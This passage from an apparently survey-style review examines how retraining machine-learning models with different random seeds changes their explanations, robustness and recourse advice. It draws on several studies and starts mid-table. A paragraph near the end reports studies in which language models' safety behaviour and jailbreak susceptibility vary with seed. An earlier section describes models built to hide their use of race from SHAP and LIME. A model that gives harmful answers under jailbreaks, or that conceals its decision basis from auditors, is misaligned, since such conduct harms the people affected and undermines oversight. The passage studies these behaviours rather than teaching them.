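| UCI Credit Card | 100 people | 79.4 | 51.1 | 54.9 | 9.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Average applicant | 66.9 | 54.1 | 19.5 | 13.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100 people | 59.9 | 35.6 | 29.0 | 10.4 |
| Safe Driver | Average applicant | 78.4 | 48.1 | 34.2 | 2.5 |
| Safe Driver | 100 people | 76.6 | 43.4 | 23.6 | 0.6 |

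Top-3 disagreement ran from 35.6% to 83.5%, and it exceeded 50% in nine of the twelve settings. Top-5 contradiction ran from 0.6% to 62.7%.

Changing the seed alone changes the list of main reasons for many people. Mixing model types, settings and training data raises top-3 disagreement further, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Contradictions depend much more on the mix. Brunet and colleagues describe them as roughly ten times rarer in the seed-only sets, but the ratio in the table varies widely. For the top five features, the mixed set had 39 times as many contradictions as the seed-only set in one Safe Driver setting and only 1.4 times as many in one Give Me Some Credit setting. An insurer that commits to one configuration would avoid nearly all contradictions on the Safe Driver data, but a lender doing the same on Give Me Some Credit would still have them for more than one person in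 ten.

Both measures are strict. If a person's third and fourth features are almost tied, a tiny change swaps them, and the swap counts as full disagreement. A contradiction requires the feature to be in the top five for only one of the two models, so its contribution under the other model may be close to zero. Some of the contradictions are therefore probably minor.

Other differences between explanations would matter to the person concerned. Brunet and colleagues plotted the explanations for one credit card holder from all the models that differed only in their random seed. They chose this person from those whose explanations agreed least. The repayment variable "pay_2" was among the five main reasons under some models and had the opposite effect under others, although the models predicted similar risks. The dataset has several repayment variables, which probably correlate strongly. If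 so, the case fits the theory for linear models, in which correlated features are the most prone to sign reversals. Brunet and colleagues did not test this, and they do not explain why the rates differ so much between datasets.

### Uncertain predictions and unstable explanations

Brunet and colleagues tested whether a lender could find unstable explanations by looking for uncertain predictions. For each person, they measured the models' epistemic uncertainty, which is high when individual models confidently disagree about the prediction. They compared this with the average share of the top five features on which two models agreed, including the sign.

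If less certain predictions had less stable explanations, the rank correlation between uncertainty and stability would be strongly negative. On UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver it was between −0.17 and 0.23, close to no relationship. On Give Me Some Credit it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so uncertainty would give a lender some warning that an explanation is unstable. To find out which case applies, a lender would have to retrain the model and compare explanations, which would reveal the unstable ones directly.

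### Experiments on text and small networks

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, had earlier found that the seed affects explanations of text classifiers. They trained networks with ten different seeds and otherwise identical settings, and saw similar patterns when they repeated part of the work with 100 seeds. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital notes. They explained each classification using attention (the weights a network places on different words), gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two networks classified the same text correctly and with high confidence but placed their attention on completely different words.

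This experiment kept all ten models, whatever their accuracy. For one type of network, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points on news stories but 2.26 on hospital notes about diabetes, where attention was also especially unstable. Some of the instability on the hospital notes may therefore come from differences between better and worse models. That is less of a concern for the news stories, where LIME explanations also changed with the seed.

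Madhyastha and Jain reduced the differences by keeping a running average of the weights within a single training run and repeatedly restarting from that average. In one case this cut the divergence between attention patterns by about 60%. Average accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly, but on the diabetes notes it fell from 87.4% to 85.9% for one type of network. As with a ridge penalty, the results are more consistent because the method favors some solutions over others, which adds no evidence about which words matter.

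Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, controlled accuracy and randomness more tightly. They varied only the starting weights, so every network saw the same data in the same order. They trained 100 networks on each of three small tabular datasets (measurements of dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 networks on news stories. They kept those with accuracy within 5% of the best, which removed almost none except on the radar data, where 51 of 100 remained. The accuracy of the remaining networks had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

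The networks also predicted nearly identical probabilities. The average distance between two networks was between 0.002 and 0.032, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Müller and colleagues compared explanations only for inputs that both networks placed in the same class, so differences in the predicted class cannot account for their findings.

The lists of top features differed widely in nearly every combination of dataset and explanation method. But for gradient-based methods on the simpler tabular datasets, the straight-line distances between attributions were small and varied little. These results are compatible because small numerical changes can reorder features with similar attributions. Retraining could therefore change the ranked list of reasons a bank shows applicants, even though a developer who plots all the attributions might see little change.

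Ganesh and colleagues cite eight studies, including the one by Müller and colleagues, in which near-optimal models produced conflicting attributions.

### Noise in the explanation method

The disagreement between explanations could come mostly from the explanation method rather than the models, because sampling noise in Shapley values can be large. For example, Rule A uses only income, and the rejected loan applicant's income is −0.30. The attribution for income is −0.30 minus the average income of the reference sample. With 100 randomly chosen people, that average is typically off by about 0.1, so one run might return −0.40 and the next −0.20 for the same rule.

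Brunet and colleagues kept this noise from looking like disagreement between models by using the same artificial inputs to explain every model. To estimate a Shapley value, the software builds these inputs by combining some features from the applicant with the rest from a reference, then runs the model on them. The estimate is a fixed formula applied to the model's outputs, so when the inputs are shared, any difference between two models' explanations must come from a difference in their outputs on those inputs.

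Sharing also reduces the error in the comparison. Shapley values are additive, so the difference between two models' attributions equals the attribution for the difference between their scores. If the two scores are similar on the artificial inputs, this difference is small, and so is its sampling error.

The method still affects how large the disagreement appears. For the same seed-only models on UCI Credit Card, top-3 disagreement was 72.1% with the average applicant as reference and 51.1% with the sample of 100 people. Artificial inputs can also describe people who could not exist, such as someone with no credit cards and a large card balance. Training data provide little information about what a model should do with such inputs, so equally accurate models can differ on them. Some of the disagreement in these experiments may therefore come from how the models treat impossible applicants.

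*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares the two sources of disagreement by varying the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then varying the sample of 100 reference people with the model fixed. On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On the two larger ones, with about 45,000 records each, resampling the reference people changed them more. For one neural network on Give Me Some Credit, one of the larger datasets, drawing a new reference sample changed the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The software did not allow full control of its internal randomness, so this figure may include other sampling noise.

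The objection is therefore a serious one for any study that draws fresh samples for each model, especially on large datasets, but it does not apply to Brunet and colleagues' comparison. If a bank retrained its model and also drew new samples, its applicants' explanations could change for either reason, so the comparison's figures may understate how often explanations change in practice.

Removing the sampling noise does not necessarily make the explanations more accurate. Software can replace the random reference sample with a small set of typical cases, which makes repeated runs nearly identical. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features computed with typical cases differed markedly from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with random samples. The explanations based on typical cases are consistent, but they are computed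 against a slightly different reference.

Explanation methods that use no sampling provide a second answer to the objection. Plain gradients and attention follow directly from the model's weights and the input. Madhyastha and Jain found that both changed with the seed, and Müller and colleagues found the same for gradients.

Müller and colleagues also repeated each sampling-based explanation ten times on the same network. Their software's default number of samples was too low for many of the networks, so they raised it to 300 for KernelSHAP (a common way of estimating Shapley values) and LIME. Even then, repeated KernelSHAP explanations of the same news classifier differed widely, so the gradient results are better evidence about the models.

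### Two methods disagreeing about one model

Disagreement can also arise when the model is fixed and the explanation method changes. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, give an example in which a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. They explained this one prediction with four methods:

- Plain gradients put a measure of family history first.
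- SHAP put glucose first and counted body mass index against a diagnosis of diabetes.
- LIME counted glucose and body mass index in favour of the diagnosis and insulin against it.
- Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the patient's data, counted glucose and body mass index in favour and blood pressure against.

Researchers call this the disagreement problem. It is separate from model multiplicity because it involves only one model. The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change, while SHAP compares the patient with a reference population. If researchers explained one model with SHAP and another with LIME, they could not tell whether a difference came from the models or the methods, so retraining experiments use the same method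 within each comparison.

Retraining a network can change which explanation methods agree with each other. For each network, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten possible pairs of their five methods from most to least similar, then checked whether different networks trained on the same data produced the same ranking. When they compared lists of top features, the average rank correlation between networks was only 0.57 to 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures are probably too high, because the averages include only statistically significant correlations, and a weak correlation between rankings of ten items cannot be significant. A developer who finds that two methods agree about one network therefore cannot assume that they will agree after retraining.

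### Using explanations to tell similar models apart

Explanations might help a developer choose between similar models that work differently inside. Rawal and colleagues argue that this is one purpose of explanations. They propose a principle called model relativism, under which models that make similar predictions by different mechanisms should have different explanations.

Several common ways of grading explanations can miss differences between models. They compare an explanation with a supposed correct answer, which for a linear model is its list of weights, but they use only the signs and order of the features. Suppose one model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Any explanation receives the same grade for both models, although the second relies less on the first feature.

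Rawal and colleagues' alternative, called AXE, needs no correct answer. For each person, it works as follows:

1. Take the few features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the person.

The grade is the share of people for whom the guess is right, so an explanation does well if the features it names are enough to predict the model's output.

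AXE was tested on models built to deceive explanation methods. These models used only race or gender to make decisions on realistic data, but used harmless features on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP and LIME create, so that those methods would report the harmless features as important. In all ten tests, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature higher (0.955 to 1.000) than those that named the harmless features (0.680 to 0.765). Of two existing measures based on how the output changes when features are altered, one failed in three of the ten tests and the other in seven.

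But this was an easy case for AXE because each model relied on a single feature, which was enough to recover its decisions. Correlated features are harder to tell apart. In the loan example, Rule A uses only income, but savings alone can predict 95.5% of its decisions, so an explanation that wrongly named savings would score about 0.955, only slightly below the correct one.

AXE is also limited because the only information it uses about a model is its predictions on the dataset. If two models make identical predictions there, AXE grades any given explanation the same for both, however differently the models work.

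### Models with identical behaviour and different attributions

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied this situation in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Two of them had earlier found, in *Rashomon in the Streets*, that models with similar validation performance at predicting actions in driving scenes gave clearly different explanations for the same predictions. The later experiment required the models to behave identically.

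Gross and colleagues trained 100 neural networks, each with a different seed, to drive a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks learned to imitate an optimal policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, which a program had already computed. Passengers appear at random, so a few test drives could not prove that two networks behave alike. The researchers used a model checker, a program that works out every situation a network can reach and the probability of each transition. With it, they found that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

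Gross and colleagues then used gradients to rank the ten input features by overall importance for each network. The rankings differed, but only modestly. They print the rankings of 21 networks, which fall into nine patterns. The same four features come first in all nine: whether the task is over, the remaining fuel and the taxi's two coordinates. Comparing only which features are in the top four would therefore show complete agreement, but they count any change in the order, however small, as a difference.

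Five of these networks behaved identically on the original task, which had five jobs, but had learned rules that gave very different results on a longer one. With seven jobs, one network always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 17.6% of the time, and two never did.

The experiment does not show that the attributions could have predicted these failures, because Gross and colleagues did not check whether networks with different rankings diverged more on the longer task than networks with the same ranking. They leave the relationship between attributions and later behaviour to future work.

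Still, the result is a problem for another of Rawal and colleagues' principles, that explanations for realistic inputs should not depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic ones. The principle protects against deceptive models. But the taxi networks behaved identically on every input possible in the original task, so explanations that follow the principle would probably leave out the difference that mattered later.

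### Whether explanations should change with the model

A defender of these methods can accept all the evidence and reply that a faithful explanation should change when the model does. Rule A ignores savings and Rule B ignores income, so the same explanation cannot be right for both. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may disagree because each is highly faithful to a different model, and Rawal and colleagues require explanations to change with the model.

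The reply is convincing when the purpose is to inspect a particular model. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's current model uses race needs an explanation of that model, and the bank cannot defend itself by showing that another model would have avoided race.

It is much less convincing as an answer to a rejected applicant. The explanation may correctly describe how the bank's model reached its decision, but the bank may have that model rather than one of 99 others because of a random seed. Brunet and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that existing credit lines counted heavily against the application, and then that a trivially different model would have counted them in its favour. They argue that explanations may be of little value to applicants, or even harmful, without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use. They also want lenders to tell people exactly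 what an explanation covers. As they note, human decision-makers may be inconsistent in their reasons too, and comparing them with models would be useful.

Müller and colleagues warn that updating a model can change its explanations drastically even when accuracy hardly changes, which may confuse users who expect consistency. Companies sometimes store explanations to save computing costs, and these would not describe the updated model.

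Researchers who use explanations to learn about the world also need more than an explanation that is faithful to one model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines this practice in business research, identifies the Rashomon effect as a main reason why explanations fail to match the relationships in the data. Retraining reveals some of the other relationships that the data allow, but Müller and colleagues found so much variety that they think a few models are highly unlikely to reveal them all. A claim that income matters for repayment is safer if it rests on the range of income's importance across the whole Rashomon set. Researchers can compute this range for some simple model classes.

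## Retraining experiments on robustness

Researchers have also used retraining to study robustness. These experiments measure three quantities, and networks that match on one can differ on another:

- Researchers usually estimate adversarial robustness by attacking the network. The share of inputs that survive is an upper limit on the share that are truly safe.
- Certified robustness, the share of inputs with a proof of resistance, is a lower limit, because the verifier may miss a proof that exists.
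- Accuracy under shifted conditions is, for example, the share of blurred photographs that a network labels correctly. Nobody picks the blur to do the most damage, and the change may be large.

Rules A and B from the loan example tie on accuracy and certified robustness, but a shift in the data can still make one more accurate than the other. If a fault in the bank's records replaced every income with a random number, Rule A would be right half the time, while Rule B, which ignores income, would still be right for 97.7% of people.

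### Weak points that change with the seed

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, observed that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights have different weak points. D'Amour and colleagues later showed mathematically how this can happen. They analyzed a simple network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the last layer. When both the network and the dataset are very large, two such networks with different first layers have nearly the same error on ordinary data, but their predictions differ about as much as that error allows. Someone who knows one of the networks can choose a small shift that, added to every input, roughly triples that network's error but hardly affects the other network.

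The other network is no safer overall, since a different shift would damage it just as much. In this model, the seed determines which shifts are dangerous, but not how dangerous the worst one is. Hsu and colleagues' formula implies the same for linear classifiers.

Adversarial training teaches networks to resist attacks by also training them on inputs altered to cause errors. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks trained this way for the same task end up highly similar, whatever their architecture or starting weights. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this idea on three image datasets. On ordinary images, pairs of more robust networks agreed less often.

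Klabunde and colleagues compared different architectures, so the seed is only one possible source of the disagreement. Lower accuracy may be another, because adversarial training tends to make networks misclassify more ordinary images, and networks that make more mistakes can disagree more often. However, much of the disagreement was in the last layer, which turns a network's internal description of an image into a label. Retraining only this layer made the predictions more similar.

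### Proofs of resistance for ten seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness depends on the seed. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained 10 networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 10 on photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to sort by whether they showed frost. All were small ResNets with four layers, working on greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Within each dataset, only the seed differed.
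2. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images.
3. They took the first 100 test images from each dataset and ran a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Each proof had to cover every change that alters no pixel by more than a set amount ε.
4. They allowed five minutes for each proof and counted the successes.

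They repeated the count for several values of ε, chosen so that the average network had proofs for most images at the lowest ε and few at the highest. To see whether a seed that gave more proofs on some images also gave more on others, they counted proofs separately for the first 50 images and the last 50, and correlated the counts across the ten networks.

| Dataset | Perturbation size ε | Mean share with a proof (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
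|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

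The standard deviation of accuracy across the MNIST networks was 0.057 percentage points. For certified robustness at a perturbation size of 0.007, it was 28.9 points, about 500 times as large, and the most and least robust networks differed by 83 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for certified robustness.

The factor of 500 makes the effect look larger than it is. The accuracies could vary little because Le and Cao stopped training at a threshold close to 100%. Certified robustness can vary most when about half the images have proofs. Its standard deviation would be small at a tiny perturbation size, where every network would have proofs for nearly all images, and at a large one, where every network would have proofs for almost none.

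The spread between seeds looks much less dramatic when converted into perturbation sizes. An MNIST network one standard deviation above the mean has proofs for about 83 of the 100 images at a size of 0.007, while the average network has proofs for about 82 at 0.006. The better seed therefore tolerates changes roughly a sixth larger. The difference still matters if a safety requirement specifies a fixed size, because one seed could pass easily and another could fail.

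### Whether a good seed stays good

A network could have many proofs only because it happened to suit the 100 images. Jordan (2023) had examined this possibility for accuracy in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changing only the seed. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all the differences in test accuracy were luck.

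Jordan also derived a way to separate luck from real differences. Let V be the variance of the test error rate across networks, n the number of test inputs, and pᵢ the share of networks that get input i wrong. The variance of the networks' true error rates is then, on average,

n/(n − 1) × [ V − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ].

The subtracted term is the variance expected if each network's mistakes on different inputs were independent. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent mistakes would have produced 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a real standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

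The same reasoning applies to Le and Cao's proofs. With 100 images, independent successes and failures would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. The standard deviations on MNIST are four to six times that, so those networks do differ. The correlations support this conclusion, since a seed that did well on one half of the digits almost always did well on the other.

On the Mars images, the standard deviations for perturbation sizes from 0.0005 to 0.0008 lie between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what chance could produce. The correlations are also weakest there. At 0.0009, where the standard deviation is 11.8 points, the correlation rises to 0.733. (The paper's discussion of related work gives correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% and a standard deviation of 28.8. In its results tables the lowest correlations are 96.6% and 31.1%, and the standard deviation is 28.9.)

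Le and Cao interpret the weak correlations as evidence that certified robustness may not carry over to new images. A simpler explanation is that the Mars networks do not differ much at those sizes. The two main findings, that variation is extreme and that seeds that do well on some images may not do well on others, mostly come from different datasets. More test images would probably reduce the spread on Mars but not on MNIST.

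Since a proof concerns one particular network, a company could train ten and deploy the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed to the test images, and that a large gain from changing a seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task. The company can meet the first objection by choosing the seed on one set of images and verifying the network on another. On MNIST, the chosen network would very probably do well on the second set too. This doesn't settle the second objection, but the proofs are valid whether or not the network has learned the structure of the task.

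### Limits of the certification experiment

Ten networks is a small sample for estimating a standard deviation. If certified robustness is roughly normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 11.8 points runs from about 8 to 22. The correlations are even less certain. For a correlation of 0.31 across ten networks, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The networks are also very small by current standards. Le and Cao chose one small architecture because verification takes so much computation, and they call the work preliminary.

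A missing proof may mean that a harmful change exists, or only that the verifier ran out of time. Le and Cao count only the proofs, so some seeds may have produced networks that are harder to analyze but no less robust. They set a five-minute limit because α,β-CROWN had solved the vast majority of the competition problems it could solve within that time. This makes timeouts less of a worry, but those problems involved other networks.

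Stopping at an accuracy threshold creates another uncertainty, since some seeds may have reached it after much less training than others. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, found this in small vision transformers, a type of image network. Under one accuracy-based stopping rule, two runs that differed only in their seed stopped 145 epochs (passes through the training data) apart. Across 15 runs with related training methods, networks that trained longer kept a larger fraction of their accuracy on shifted images (correlation 0.978).

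Ponnock's networks also differed in ordinary accuracy, and the relationship reverses under another common definition of robustness, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of training time. It also concerns robustness to shifted images, not proofs of robustness. Still, part of the spread that Le and Cao attribute to the seed may come from the length of training, and repeating the experiment with a fixed number of epochs would show how much.

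Le and Cao also use their results to question published progress. They collected 11 papers on improving certified robustness and noted the largest improvement in each, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. None of the papers reported a confidence interval. The standard deviation on MNIST is far above all these improvements. On the Mars images, the highest standard deviation is significantly above 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not significantly above 9.85 (p = 0.17). Even the result for 8.5 is weak, because Le and Cao tested the largest of six standard deviations, which is more likely to be high by chance.

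The comparison with these papers is also indirect. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas the 11 papers propose methods for making networks easier to certify or more robust. Networks trained with those methods may vary either less or more across seeds than Le and Cao's did. Researchers would have to retrain them to find out, which is a good reason to follow Le and Cao's advice and report the variation.

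### Why a shift can separate equally good models

A model of an epidemic shows in a few lines how fitting one set of conditions can leave another undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues use the standard model in which the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

β(S/N)I − I/D.

Here β is the transmission rate, D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and S/N is the share of the population who can still catch the disease. Early in an epidemic this share is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from the early data, but not β or D separately.

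Suppose infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. An infectious period D of one day with a transmission rate β of 1.2 per day fits the early data, and so does a D of 20 days with a β of 0.25. But the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is 1.5% for the one-day period and 48% for the 20-day period. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used by the fitting program.

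Nobody can write down the equally good solutions for a large neural network in this way. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrain the network with small arbitrary changes, usually to the seed. They confirm that the resulting networks perform about equally well on standard test data, then run them on a stress test. Before attributing the differences to underspecification, they check three properties:

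- Size: the results should vary by much more than standard accuracy does, or by an amount that is large compared with some outside benchmark, such as the difference between architectures.
- Unpredictability: standard accuracy should be a poor guide to the results. If the two rise and fall together, the networks were probably not equally good to begin with.
- Systematic difference: the variation should exceed what would appear if mistakes fell at random among the networks.

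The checks measure variation between networks because poor average performance can have causes other than underspecification. If the training data contain a misleading clue that helps on standard tests, every retrained network will tend to rely on it and fail in the same way, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. When only some networks from the same pipeline fail, the cause is underspecification.

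### Corrupted and unusual photographs

D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark collection. They trained 50 ResNet-50s, a standard image network, changing only the seed. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the new starting weights.

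One stress test was ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and blur to the standard test images. The other was ObjectNet, which has photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the most severe level of corruption.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
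|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy on pixelated images is 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large as on ordinary images. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so independent mistakes could account for at most about 0.2 points of this. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart. But pixelation is the most extreme case in the table, and altered brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

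All the ResNet-50s did badly on pixelated images, losing 56 points on average, so most of the loss is common to all of them. A developer who needs to classify such images would gain far more by switching to BiT than by choosing the best ResNet-50.

Standard accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images. The 95% confidence interval for every correlation between the two included zero, although with 30 or 50 networks this does not rule out a modest relationship. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with standard accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT. The interval for BiT excluded zero, so BiT networks with better standard accuracy also tended to do better on ObjectNet.

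D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the small standard deviations on ObjectNet by comparing them with the variation that would arise if mistakes were distributed at random among the networks. Chance would rarely produce as much variation as they saw (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and less than 0.001 for BiT). On the standard images, the differences in accuracy were consistent with chance (p = 0.20 and 0.47). This suggests that the networks are equally good at the original task but differ in how well they recognize objects in unusual settings.

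Models with nearly equal average accuracy can still disagree on individual images. Two ResNet-50s disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images of the kinds of objects in ObjectNet. On ObjectNet itself they disagreed on 50.9%, though their accuracies differed by less than a point. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4% to 25.3%. D'Amour and colleagues also found variation across retrained networks in medical imaging and across genetic risk scores built from different but equivalent features.

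### A thousand networks and several kinds of shift

Jordan repeated this kind of comparison with 1,000 ResNet-18s, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and used the variance formula to remove the effect of luck. The table shows the estimated standard deviation of the networks' true accuracy.

| Test images | Real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 |
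| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes art and cartoons | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches | 0.257 |

The real differences are five to eight times as large on the three shifted sets as on standard images. This confirms D'Amour and colleagues' finding with many more networks, and the figure for ObjectNet is close to theirs. The differences are still modest in absolute terms, since the best and worst networks in a typical group of 50 would be a little over one percentage point apart on the sketches.

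Almost no seed did well on every test set. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, and most other pairs of test sets were about as weakly related. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy on one explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on the other, probably because both contain many sketch-like images. A developer who picks a seed because it does well on one kind of shift should therefore expect little benefit on another.

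Jordan says the cause is unknown but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, based on logistic regression. Training determines how a model treats inputs like its training data. On inputs unlike that data, the starting weights have more influence, so different seeds lead to more varied behaviour. ImageNet-V2 resembles the training images and ImageNet-Sketch does not, which fits the pattern in the table.

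### Recent results and pretrained models

This variation is easy to overlook. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a way of training image networks to cope with corruption, and includes a test with eight seeds. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% on ordinary ImageNet images and from 34.2% to 37.6% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The paper describes the variance as minimal, but the standard deviation on the corrupted images is about 1.0 point, seven times that on the ordinary ones.

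All eight networks did better on the corrupted images than the comparison network, which scored 32.9%, so the method probably helps. But the improvement ranges from 1.3 points with the worst seed to 4.7 with the best, and a paper based on only one network could have reported either figure. *Suppress and Diversify* gives only one result for the comparison network, whose score would presumably vary with the seed too.

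The BiT results show that a large network with extensive pretraining can still be underspecified. Compared with ResNet-50, BiT varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues started all 30 BiT runs from the same pretrained network, so their experiment left out any variation from pretraining, which is the much longer stage of training.

Studies have found that language models' safety behaviour varies with the random seeds used in both pretraining and later training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often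 models failed to refuse each of a shared set of harmful requests. The average correlation was 0.984 between models that differed only in the seed for later training, but 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds.

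## Retraining experiments on recourse

A lender's advice is useful only if the lender's model approves the applicant who follows it. Researchers check this with a transfer test. They use one model to compute a recommended change, then submit the changed application to other models of similar accuracy. The invalidation rate is the share of those other models that reject the changed application, averaged over applicants.

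In the loan example, five of the six possible transfers between the three rules fail. But those rules were chosen to differ sharply, and the models a developer trains may be more alike.

### Crossing the boundary or joining real applicants

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, ran an early version of the test on two credit datasets. One was Give Me Some Credit, where they held age and number of dependants fixed and let the other eight features change. The other was HELOC, which has 23 features from the credit records of US homeowners who applied for a credit line. They compared three ways of finding a recommendation:

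- Growing spheres searches outward from the applicant until it reaches a point that the model approves.
- Actionable recourse uses integer programming to find the cheapest permitted change to a linear model's decision.
- Autoencoder search first trains a network to compress and reconstruct applications, so that its outputs resemble real ones. It then looks for an approved application whose compressed description is close to the applicant's.

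Growing spheres and actionable recourse look only for small changes to the input that cross the decision boundary, whereas autoencoder search looks for changes that land among real data points. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the recommendations on linear models and random forests with various settings, all with error rates within five percentage points of the original model's. They also tested recommendations made for linear models on forests, and vice versa.

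Autoencoder search produced the recommendations that transferred best in almost every comparison. The exception was the transfer from forests to linear models on HELOC, where it did slightly worse. Pawelczyk and colleagues show the transfer rates only in charts, and a tolerance of five points is loose enough to let in some models that are noticeably worse. Their worked example is more informative about the cause. It gives the recommendations for one rejected person in Give Me Some Credit, of which these are the most telling lines:

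| Feature | Applicant | Growing spheres | Actionable recourse | Autoencoder search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
| Property loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Growing spheres recommends a negative number of property loans, and actionable recourse recommends paying 60–89 days late twice. Such advice exploits peculiarities of one model that other models need not share. Autoencoder search recommends a clean payment record. People with clean records are a large group who mostly repay, so a model that rejected them would lose accuracy. Similarly accurate models are therefore likely to accept them.

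The advice that transfers better also requires larger changes from the applicant. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure these changes in percentiles, both as a total and as the largest single shift. If an applicant moves from the 40th to the 55th percentile of income and from the 30th to the 20th percentile of debt, the total shift is 25 points and the largest single shift is 15. Autoencoder search tended to require larger shifts on both measures and both datasets.

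They also state that, with an ideal generative model, landing among real data requires less than twice the change needed to cross the boundary. This cannot hold in general. If the boundary is 0.1 away but the nearest approved people are 1 away, reaching them requires ten times the change.

### A new seed or one missing record

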